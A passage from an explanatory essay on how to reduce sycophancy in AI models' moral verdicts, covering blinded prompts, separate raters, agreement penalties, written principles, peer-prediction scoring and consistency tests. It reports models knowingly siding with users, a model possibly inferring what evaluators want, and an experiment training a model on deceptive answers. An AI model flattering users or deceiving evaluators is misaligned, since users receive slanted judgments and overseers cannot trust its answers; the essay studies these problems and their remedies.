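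Christian and Mazor also showed the models the blinded verdict and let them decide what to tell the user. GPT-4.1 followed that verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't, which brought back part of the bias toward the user. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. Whether or not that description is right, a developer who wants the unbiased verdict should deliver the blinded one unchanged.

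### Rewording what the user says

Most users don't supply both sides of a dispute, so developers may have to work with a single message. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) took 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as statements of varying confidence. AI graders scored three models' answers for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. The models showed almost no sycophancy when answering questions but more when responding to statements, especially when the user sounded convinced.

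The researchers then tried several ways of treating the statements before the model answered. Their estimates imply these effects (the last row comes from a separate experiment on first-person statements):

| Treatment | Odds of a higher sycophancy score divided by |
|---|---|
| Another model turns the statement into a question and passes on only the question | 5.4 |
| The answering model turns the statement into a question itself | 2.6 |
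| The prompt tells the model not to be sycophantic | 1.9 |
| The model changes "I believe" to "the user believes" | 1.3 |

As in the disputes, hiding the user's view worked best when the answering model never received it. Changing the pronoun did little, presumably because the opinion was still in the prompt. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that sycophancy came mainly from the user stating an opinion, and that the user's claimed expertise hardly mattered. But removing the opinion may not be enough for moral questions, since Fourie and colleagues found that a user's implied occupation could change a small model's ratings of wrongdoing.

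Turning statements into questions probably helps less when users ask about quarrels. The mother who went out without making dinner already asks a question, but her story shows which answer she hopes for. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested a method that keeps the user's words but has the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero in six models, and the models still responded to genuine evidence.

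Some newer models may not need much of either remedy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) compared models' verdicts on posts from the Reddit forum with their verdicts on neutral third-person versions. Each post scored 1 if the model blamed the poster more in the third-person version, 0 if it blamed them less, and 0.5 if there was no difference. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so they had no net lean toward the user. Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.56, so shifts in the user's favour outnumbered shifts against the user by 12 per 100 posts.

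That is a big improvement on the older models that Li and colleagues tested, although an average near 0.5 can hide errors in both directions. Claude and Gemini also became less independent when Isley and colleagues told them to respond more receptively, by acknowledging the user's perspective and softening their language. Claude's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. Instructions like these may partly explain why most of the consumer apps in Klem and Peters' study leaned further than the same models did through the API.

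This problem largely went away when the model wrote its answer first, then revised the tone while keeping its original judgment. Claude scored 0.48 and Gemini 0.50, and both sounded much more receptive than before. This method preserves the model's first verdict, so a model that already favors the user would still favor them.

### What blinding costs

Some facts about the people involved are morally relevant. Whether a joke about an ethnic group was wrong may depend on whether the person telling it belongs to that group. Christian and Mazor acknowledge that fairness sometimes requires knowing such facts. A third-person version can keep the relevant facts and hide only which person is asking, but those facts may reveal who the user is.

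The story itself can also reveal the audience's view. The mother's account calls her evening a "much-needed night out", and putting it in the third person doesn't change that. An editor could cut the phrase, but how badly she needed a break may matter to whether she did anything wrong. Deciding what to cut is therefore part of the moral judgment, and the editor is usually another AI model. Models also miss simpler clues. In a related experiment on race and gender, Christian and Mazor let GPT-4.1 write its own blinded prompts, and it left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of them, depending on the instruction.

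Evaluators can avoid some of these clues by recording the judge's verdict before the user gives an opinion. But the user may later add an important fact, such as that there was money on the table for a pizza. The judge should then reconsider the case with the new fact but without the user's protests.

Rewording can also change the question. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), which had models simulate people answering surveys, found that third-person wording brought their answers closer to those of real people. It suggests three possible reasons: the model may respond less as if it were being evaluated, may no longer have a user to agree with, or may start predicting how a population would answer. If the last explanation applies to moral questions, third-person wording could lead the model to give the popular opinion instead of the user's. A model that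 detects an evaluation may also infer which answer the evaluators want, even if the prompt contains nobody's opinion.

Even if the audience's view were perfectly hidden, the judge would still have its own fixed views. The models that Li and colleagues tested disagreed widely with one another about the same narrators, even when judging them as strangers.

### Having someone else rate the answer

Developers can also withhold the user's view during training by having someone other than the prompt's author rate the answers. Shapira and colleagues expect this to reduce sycophancy.

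Suppose 70% of people would blame the mother for the missing dinner, while she and her teenager each blame the other. Raters choose the answer that matches their own opinion 80% of the time. The starting model clears each of them half the time, and training has a strength of β = 1. The training formula then gives:

| Who rates the answers | Mother hears "not at fault" | Teenager hears "not at fault" |
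|---|---|---|
| The person who asked | 80% | 80% |
| Separate raters, 70% of whom blame the mother | 38% | 62% |
| Separate raters, evenly divided | 50% | 50% |

Separate raters stop the model from telling both parties what they want to hear, but the model now takes the majority's side. The usual quality controls won't correct this. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, checking whether raters agree can't remove a bias they share. It can even make the bias worse. If the developer dropped half the raters who cleared the mother, on the grounds that they kept disagreeing with the rest, her chance of hearing "not at fault" would fall from 38% to 31%.

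Separate raters may also side with the user out of sympathy, so they too should see the case in the third person. Asking raters to play the part of the user invites them to adopt the user's point of view. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that raters for HH-RLHF were asked to do this.

### Rewarding approval less

The simplest way to weaken the link between approval and reward is to train less strongly on approval. In the earlier example, where training raised agreement from 40% to 64%, training a quarter as strongly would raise it only to 46%. Weaker training shrinks both leans but removes neither. As with the airline's bonus, it also weakens the incentive for any good qualities that earn approval.

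Developers could instead use approval to train a judge's tone but not its verdicts. In an experiment by Isley and colleagues, 200 people compared replies that told someone they were in the wrong with more receptive versions that reached the same verdict. They rated the receptive versions of human-written replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. People who agreed with the verdict preferred the receptive versions at least as strongly. For replies written by AI models, which were already more receptive, the difference was only 0.13 points.

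Raters can therefore reward tact without rewarding agreement if they compare only answers that reach the same verdict. That would exclude the pairs with different verdicts that train a reward model to favour agreement. This is an inference that none of these studies tested. It might not fully work, since Isley and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer made them more likely to affirm users' false beliefs.

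### Politicians and judges

Approval could also have no influence on verdicts at all, much as tenured judges don't have to worry about re-election. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), modelled when this is a good idea:

1. The public faces two decisions, one after the other. In each, one option is more popular because the public thinks it is probably right.
2. An official, who knows the right option, makes the first decision. Most officials share the public's values and want the right option, but some want the wrong one.
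3. A politician then faces an election, while a judge keeps the job regardless. In the basic version, voters haven't yet learned whether the first decision was right.
4. The official who now holds the job makes the second decision.

Politicians who value staying in office more than getting their way on the first decision always choose the popular option. The others do what they want, and voters replace them if it was unpopular. With some made-up numbers, Maskin and Tirole's formulas give these shares of correct decisions:

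| Who decides | Popular option right 60% of the time, 80% of officials share the public's values | Popular option right 90% of the time, 70% of officials share them |
|---|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 60% | 90% |
| A judge | 80% | 70% |
| A politician who mainly wants to stay in office | 70% | 80% |
| A politician who mainly wants to get their way | 82% | 78% |

The judge does well in the first column, where the public is often mistaken and most officials have good values. The judge does worst in the second column, because without accountability nobody can discipline or remove the 30% of officials whose values differ from the public's. A developer who stops training on approval likewise loses a way to find out that the model's values are bad.

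Maskin and Tirole recommend unaccountable officials when the public is poorly informed, when finding the right answer takes a lot of work, and when results are slow to appear. Results are slow to appear on moral questions, but Maskin and Tirole also class issues that are "largely matters of basic values" as familiar ones, on which the public is more likely to be right. So their model doesn't support insulating a moral judge in every case. The argument for insulation is strongest where a majority might badly harm a minority, because leaning toward the majority's opinion does the most damage there.

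The evidence on real judges is mixed. Maskin and Tirole cite a study by Besley and Payne in which people filed more employment-discrimination charges in US states where judges faced re-election, a possible sign of pandering. They also cite work suggesting that elected judges are more independent than appointed ones. Judges who don't face voters can still have an audience. In *Jobs for Justice(s)* (2017), Aney, Dam and Ko examined Indian Supreme Court cases involving the government from 1999 to 2014 and found that the prospect of government jobs after retirement influenced judges' rulings.

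### Would an insulated judge have any reason to be right?

Maskin and Tirole argue that a judge who gains nothing from approval still has a reason to get the answer right, because officials want to be remembered for good decisions, and that elections can make officials less willing to investigate. Suppose an official values making the right decision at 10 and staying in office at 6, and the popular option is right 60% of the time. Investigating is useful only in the other 40% of cases. A judge would put in effort worth up to 0.4 × 10 = 4 to learn the answer. A politician would put in only 0.4 × (10 − 6) = 1.6, because acting on an unpopular finding means losing the job, and would rather put the effort into opinion polls.

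This is a good reply for people who take pride in their decisions, but an AI model may have no such motive. If we stop rewarding approval, the model keeps what it learned from the text it was trained on and from questions with answer keys, but nothing pushes its moral verdicts to improve. It also keeps any bias it already has, including any from before preference training.

### A penalty on agreement

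Shapira and colleagues propose keeping approval training but subtracting points from answers that agree with a mistaken user. The size of the penalty follows from the training formula. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over its disagreeing ones. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Taking λ (lambda) points off every agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ), so the odds return to where they started when e^(−βλ) × m₁/m₀ = 1. That gives

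λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero.

Suppose disagreeing answers all score 0, while half the agreeing ones score 2 and half score 0. Agreeing answers score one point higher on average, but with β = 1 the penalty on them has to be ln((e² + 1)/2), or about 1.43 points, because training disproportionately favours the highest-scoring answers. Every agreeing answer loses the same amount, so the better-written ones still score higher than the others. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that agree with mistaken users no more than the starting model did, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

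One difficulty is that the correction requires knowing which users are mistaken, which is hard to establish in ethics. Suppose a user is right, the starting model agrees with them 80% of the time, and raters' preference for the correct answer gives agreement a one-point advantage in reward. With β = 1, ordinary training would raise agreement to 92%, but a one-point penalty would hold it at 80%. Applying the penalty to everyone therefore discards some of what the model would learn from good raters. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) similarly warns that a model trained not to give in may also stop revising its answers when it should.

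The other requirement is a reliable detector of agreement. Models can agree by implication or by choosing what to mention, and training will reward any form of agreement that the detector misses. A detector can also misclassify tact as agreement. When Isley and colleagues had a model make human replies more receptive, the verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases, yet the new versions scored much higher on common measures of social sycophancy. A penalty based on those measures would train models to be blunt.

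Shapira and colleagues didn't test their correction in training. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy when the adjusted reward was used to pick the best of several answers from a model. Even a perfect penalty would only stop the model's lean toward the user's views from growing. It wouldn't affect the lean toward the raters' views, because it penalizes answers that agree with the user, whatever the raters believe.

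### Replacing raters with written principles

Developers can also have an AI model grade answers against written principles. Shapira and colleagues see feedback from explicit rules or models as a way to avoid inheriting raters' biases. Anthropic uses a written constitution to train its Claude models. The 2026 version gives reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, and generally ranks ethics above helpfulness when they conflict.

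A principle can forbid siding with someone just because they are the one asking, so this approach could reduce the user-matching lean. But the model being trained still has an audience, which is now the people who wrote the principles and the model that applies them. It can therefore still pick up a rater-pool lean, though from a much smaller pool. If those people believe that parents owe teenagers a cooked dinner, or the grading model learned this from its own raters, the model being trained can learn it too.

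Principles can even restore a model's bias toward users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made a small model more sycophantic with values they had selected from 3,602 candidates as likely to have this effect. Values they picked at random increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. So written principles don't inherently make a model sycophantic, but attractive ones can, and the people who write them may not notice.

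Anthropic's figures suggest that Claude is still sometimes sycophantic. The company reports (quoted in Willison, 2026) that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The figure was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. We can't tell from these figures whether the constitution helped, because they include no comparison with a Claude trained without it.

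Written principles have one clear advantage over a pool of raters. If the developer publishes them, outsiders can read them and explain why they think a principle is wrong. It is much harder to argue with the unstated moral views of a few dozen contractors or a grading model.

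## Can moral judgment be scored without an answer key and without rewarding agreement?

Even when principles are published, someone has to decide how well a judge applied them, and with no answer key to check against, that person may reward the verdicts they agree with. Economists have designed scoring rules for questions without answer keys that reward something other than agreement.

### Paying for a forecast instead of a match

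*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a rule called *peer prediction* for settings such as product reviews, where nobody can look up the right rating. The numbers in its main example also fit raters judging the quarrel over dinner. Suppose such quarrels come in two equally common kinds. In one, 85% of careful readers would blame the parent, and in the other, 45% would. Before reading the story, a rater should therefore expect a 65% chance that any other careful reader will blame the parent.

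One rater reads the story and thinks she did nothing wrong. This makes the second kind of quarrel more likely, but the next reader still has a 54% chance of blaming her. If the developer paid raters for matching each other, this rater would do better to blame her too. Peer prediction works differently:

1. The rater reports a verdict.
2. The developer uses it to forecast the verdict of another rater, the peer. If the rater says "blame", the forecast is a 71% chance that the peer will blame the mother. If the rater says "clear", it is 54%.
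3. The peer reports a verdict, and the developer pays the first rater according to how accurate the forecast was:

score = ln P(peer's verdict | rater's verdict)

The scores are negative, but the developer can add the same amount to all of them without changing which report pays best. For the rater who privately clears the mother, they work out like this:

| Report | Score if the peer blames her (54%) | Score if the peer clears her (46%) | Average |
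|---|---|---|---|
| "Blame" | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |
| "Clear" | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |

The honest verdict scores higher on average, even though it is less likely to match the peer's. Saying "blame" is scored as a confident prediction that the peer will say the same, so the rater loses heavily when the peer doesn't. A rater who privately blames the mother also scores higher by saying so, averaging −0.60 instead of −0.67.

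The forecast already takes the prior into account, so raters have no reason to shift their reports toward it. The developer can also multiply all the scores to make raters work harder, and honest reports still score best. In the airline example, by contrast, a bigger bonus for agreement eventually made the manager's estimate worse.

Honesty is an equilibrium here, so a rater scores best by being honest if the other raters are honest too. The developer also has to know the prior, and the raters have to share it. Each rater's own verdict must change what they expect from the next rater. On a question like abortion, where everyone has seen the polls, a rater's verdict may barely change that expectation, and reporting either verdict would then score about the same. Finally, only the case itself should link two raters' verdicts. Miller and colleagues mention Prendergast's yes-men as a related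 hazard, because an employee with a hint of the boss's opinion knows more about that opinion than the case reveals.

### Paying for answers that are surprisingly common

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't require the developer to know the prior. Raters give a verdict and also predict what share of the others will give each verdict. A rater who gives verdict k scores

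ln(x_k / y_k) + α Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

Here x_k is the share of raters who gave verdict k, and y_k is the geometric mean of the raters' predictions of that share. The second part rewards accurate predictions. In it, p_j is this rater's prediction for verdict j, and the positive number α sets how much predictions count.

Suppose 40% of raters clear the mother, but the raters' average prediction was 25%. Before any score for their own predictions is added, raters who clear her score ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and those who blame her score ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. The minority verdict scores higher because it was more common than raters predicted.

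Raters don't need to know in advance which verdict will be surprisingly common. If you clear the mother, your own reaction is some evidence that others will clear her too. People who blame her lack that evidence, so you should expect the group to underestimate how common your view is. With the two kinds of quarrel from the first example and a large crowd of honest raters, someone who privately clears the mother can expect a score of 0.15 for saying so and −0.19 for blaming her. This method needs a large crowd, although later researchers designed a version for small groups.

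Neither rule rewards raters for being right. If most raters sincerely believe that a parent owes a teenager a cooked dinner, both rules encourage them to say so, even if they are wrong. But the rules do remove a rater's reason to hide an unusual opinion, which could help a developer who now discards raters for disagreeing with the rest.

### Why everyone may still say the same thing

Peer prediction has other equilibria besides honesty. If all the other raters always blame the mother, you score best by blaming her too. Everyone then scores −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 if they are all honest, so the raters have a reason to prefer giving answers that provide the developer with no information.

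In a comment on The Noisy Channel's *pluralistic ignorance and bayesian truth serum* (2010), someone who co-wrote a paper on the subject argues that any rule that scores people only against other people's reports has this problem. If you expect everyone to state a view, you can expect a better score by stating it too, even if you know that nobody holds it. If Ames was right about the Southern newspaper editors, they were in much the same position, since they privately opposed lynching but were unanimous in print.

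Prelec's rule at least makes the arrangement less rewarding. A verdict that everyone gives and everyone predicts scores ln 1, or zero, while honest raters in the example average about 0.08 before predictions are counted.

### Letting AI models score one another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. One model answers a question, and a second model, called the expert, uses that answer to predict what a third model will say. The first model's score is

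ln P(third model's answer | first model's answer) − ln P(third model's answer)

An answer therefore scores above zero only if it improves the expert's prediction. If every model always gave the same answer and the expert had learned this, that answer would score zero.

The researchers collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones then recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well. In a separate test, direct judges did worse than guessing at spotting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction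 still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

This result is encouraging for questions that people can't check. But the questions tested did have correct answers, which the researchers kept out of the scoring and used only to measure accuracy. Models that try to answer such questions correctly will tend to agree because the same answer is correct for all of them. On a moral question, they may instead agree because they learned the same opinion.

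Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium among models with different priors, if the pool is large and the priors are drawn independently from the same population. Copies of one model don't meet the independence condition, and neither do judges trained on the same raters. Suppose an AI judge reads the quarrel in the mother's favour but can tell that another judge with the same training will probably blame her. With the scores in the first table, blaming her has the higher expected score once the chance that the other judge will do so exceeds about 63%, so the first judge has the same incentive as an employee who knows the manager's opinion.

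In the training experiment, four copies of the same Llama model answered the questions, and the researchers had told one of them to deceive. The scores could expose the deceptive copy because the other three were trying to answer truthfully. A moral bias from their shared training would have biased all four in the same direction.

Today's leading models may be too alike for this purpose. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another on moral verdicts 91% of the time, compared with 88% for human annotators. The models also gave more similar reasons. When people and models picked the principles at stake in everyday wrongs from a list of ten, the average overlap between two sets of choices (the number of principles in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.42 for people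 and 0.69 for models.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models that reach the same verdicts as people do so for the same reasons. They used 500 short cases from an existing ethics benchmark, each judged by three people. The three leading models matched the majority verdict 88% to 89% of the time, but often gave different reasons than the people did.

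In one case, someone tries to excuse not paying at a toll booth by saying the car is stolen. All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. The same difference appeared across excuses. People chose "irrelevant" 38% of the time, more than any other reason, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models also cited promise-keeping much less often than people did.

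The overlap between people's and models' principles for everyday wrongs was 0.35, not far below the 0.42 between one person and another, which means much of the difference is ordinary human disagreement. The annotators also came from a pool of only five people with similar Central European backgrounds. Still, the stolen car case shows why a verdict alone can mislead. A model that objects to the theft might accept an equally irrelevant excuse from someone who had done nothing wrong.

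### Who decides which reasons count?

Scoring the reasons might catch such faults. *Discerning What Matters* splits moral competence into five abilities: picking out the relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why each one matters, reaching an overall judgment, and noticing what further information would help. In its two experiments, 590 and 586 online participants compared pairs of answers on each ability.

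On published scenarios, participants preferred GPT-4o's choice of relevant features to a layperson's about 58% of the time. On new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, GPT-4o did not clearly beat the layperson, and participants preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choice only about 41% of the time. The humans had an advantage because the researchers used the best of several human answers for each scenario but each model's first attempt.

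Professional philosophers did no better than laypeople on any of the five abilities. They may not be better at this, or the participants may have been unable to recognise better reasoning, which is Cholbi's credentials problem. On average, 72% to 73% of participants agreed on which of two answers was better. Small groups choosing at random would usually split unevenly too, so chance alone would produce a figure of roughly 60% to 65%. The scores come from people's preferences, so they measure how much people approve of the reasons.

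In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead had philosophers write a rubric for each of 1,000 dilemmas, listing points that a good analysis should cover. An AI grader then checked whether a model's answer met each one. Leading models met only about 60% to 75% of the criteria by weight. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that these scores reflect the rubrics more than the models. When they asked three leading models to write rubrics, the models' rubrics covered 84% to 89% of the content in the philosophers' rubrics.

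They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule against being too specific. After GPT-5.4 rewrote those criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The original scores were evidently a poor measure of models' moral reasoning. But the new scores are hard to interpret too, because AI models revised the criteria used to judge AI models, and the test now barely distinguishes between them. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, while the far larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2.

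Rubric writers have a lot of influence, since a change in wording can move scores by 18 points. One writer might award ten points for discussing a parent's duty to provide meals and two for discussing the mother's need for a rest, and another might do the reverse. A model trained on the first rubric would learn to dwell on the duty. A rubric written by people can therefore reward the reasons its writers already favored, instead of the verdict they favored.

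The move is still worthwhile in some cases. People who disagree about the mother may agree that both considerations matter, and a developer can ask people on each side to write criteria before they see any answers. A judge could then earn full marks with either verdict, so the scoring would give it less incentive to side with its audience. But the scoring wouldn't particularly reward the right verdict either, and a judge could score well just by listing as many considerations as possible.

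### Telling competence from imitation

A model can also learn which reasons sound good without using them to reach its verdict. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, call this the *facsimile problem*, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* gives some reason to worry about this. An AI grader placed 86% of models' explanations in the top two of six stages of moral development. Psychologists typically place about 20% of adults in those stages. The models also reasoned at nearly the same stage in every dilemma, whereas people's reasoning tends to vary with the situation.

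Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on unfamiliar cases designed so that models can't succeed by imitation. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told UAB Reporter (2026) that evaluators should vary many details of a case, some morally relevant and some not, and see which ones change the model's answer. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference.

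This tests whether a model's verdicts depend on the reasons it gives, which a rubric for written explanations can't do. Someone still has to decide which details are relevant, but people who disagree about a verdict can often agree on that. Haas and colleagues acknowledge that moral norms vary between cultures, so some tests may have to vary too.

### What consistency can rule out

Some tests don't require anyone to choose a correct verdict. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, propose four conditions that any coherent judge should meet:

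- *Stability.* Rewording a case without changing a relevant fact shouldn't change the verdict.
- *Monotonicity.* As one relevant factor grows, such as the harm at stake, the verdict may switch once but shouldn't switch back.
- *Decisiveness.* Repeating the same case shouldn't produce opposite verdicts.
- *Pareto viability.* The judge shouldn't pick an option if everyone affected prefers another one that the people in charge allow.

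The researchers tested nine leading models in three simulated jobs. In one, a support agent had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. They wrote each dilemma in five wordings at five levels of stakes, and ran each version 100 times. No model met the conditions across all three jobs. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed how often a model chose an action by 99 percentage points.

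Libert and colleagues suggest that such models aren't yet the kind of thing that can be aligned with anyone's values. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three scenarios. But if a judge's verdict depends on how a case is worded, its score on one wording is weak evidence of how it will judge another.

Telling a quarrel from both sides, as in ELEPHANT's paired stories, catches a judge that clears whoever is asking, but not one that always blames the parent. That judge can pass the other consistency tests too, and may score higher than a more accurate judge. Suppose a judge finds the right verdict 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent each time it hears a case. It will give both parties the same verdict only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The judge that always blames the parent will do so every time, so training on consistency alone would favour it.

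Evaluators can catch this judge by changing the facts. If the mother did cook dinner and the teenager refused to eat it, the verdict should probably change. A subtler bias is harder to expose. A judge that treats a cooked dinner as something parents owe teenagers would clear the mother in that version, but might still blame her if she had left money for a pizza. Evaluators could call that a mistake only if they decided that pizza money is enough, and they might agree with the judge that it isn't.

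Consistency tests can reveal a shared bias if it depends on something the raters would call irrelevant. For example, raters might blame mothers more readily than fathers for a missed dinner without realising it, and a judge trained on their verdicts could learn to do the same. Retelling the story with a father would reveal the bias, even to evaluators who share it, because few of them would defend the difference once they saw it. But the test would miss a shared belief that parents owe teenagers a cooked dinner, because that belief applies equally to mothers and fathers.
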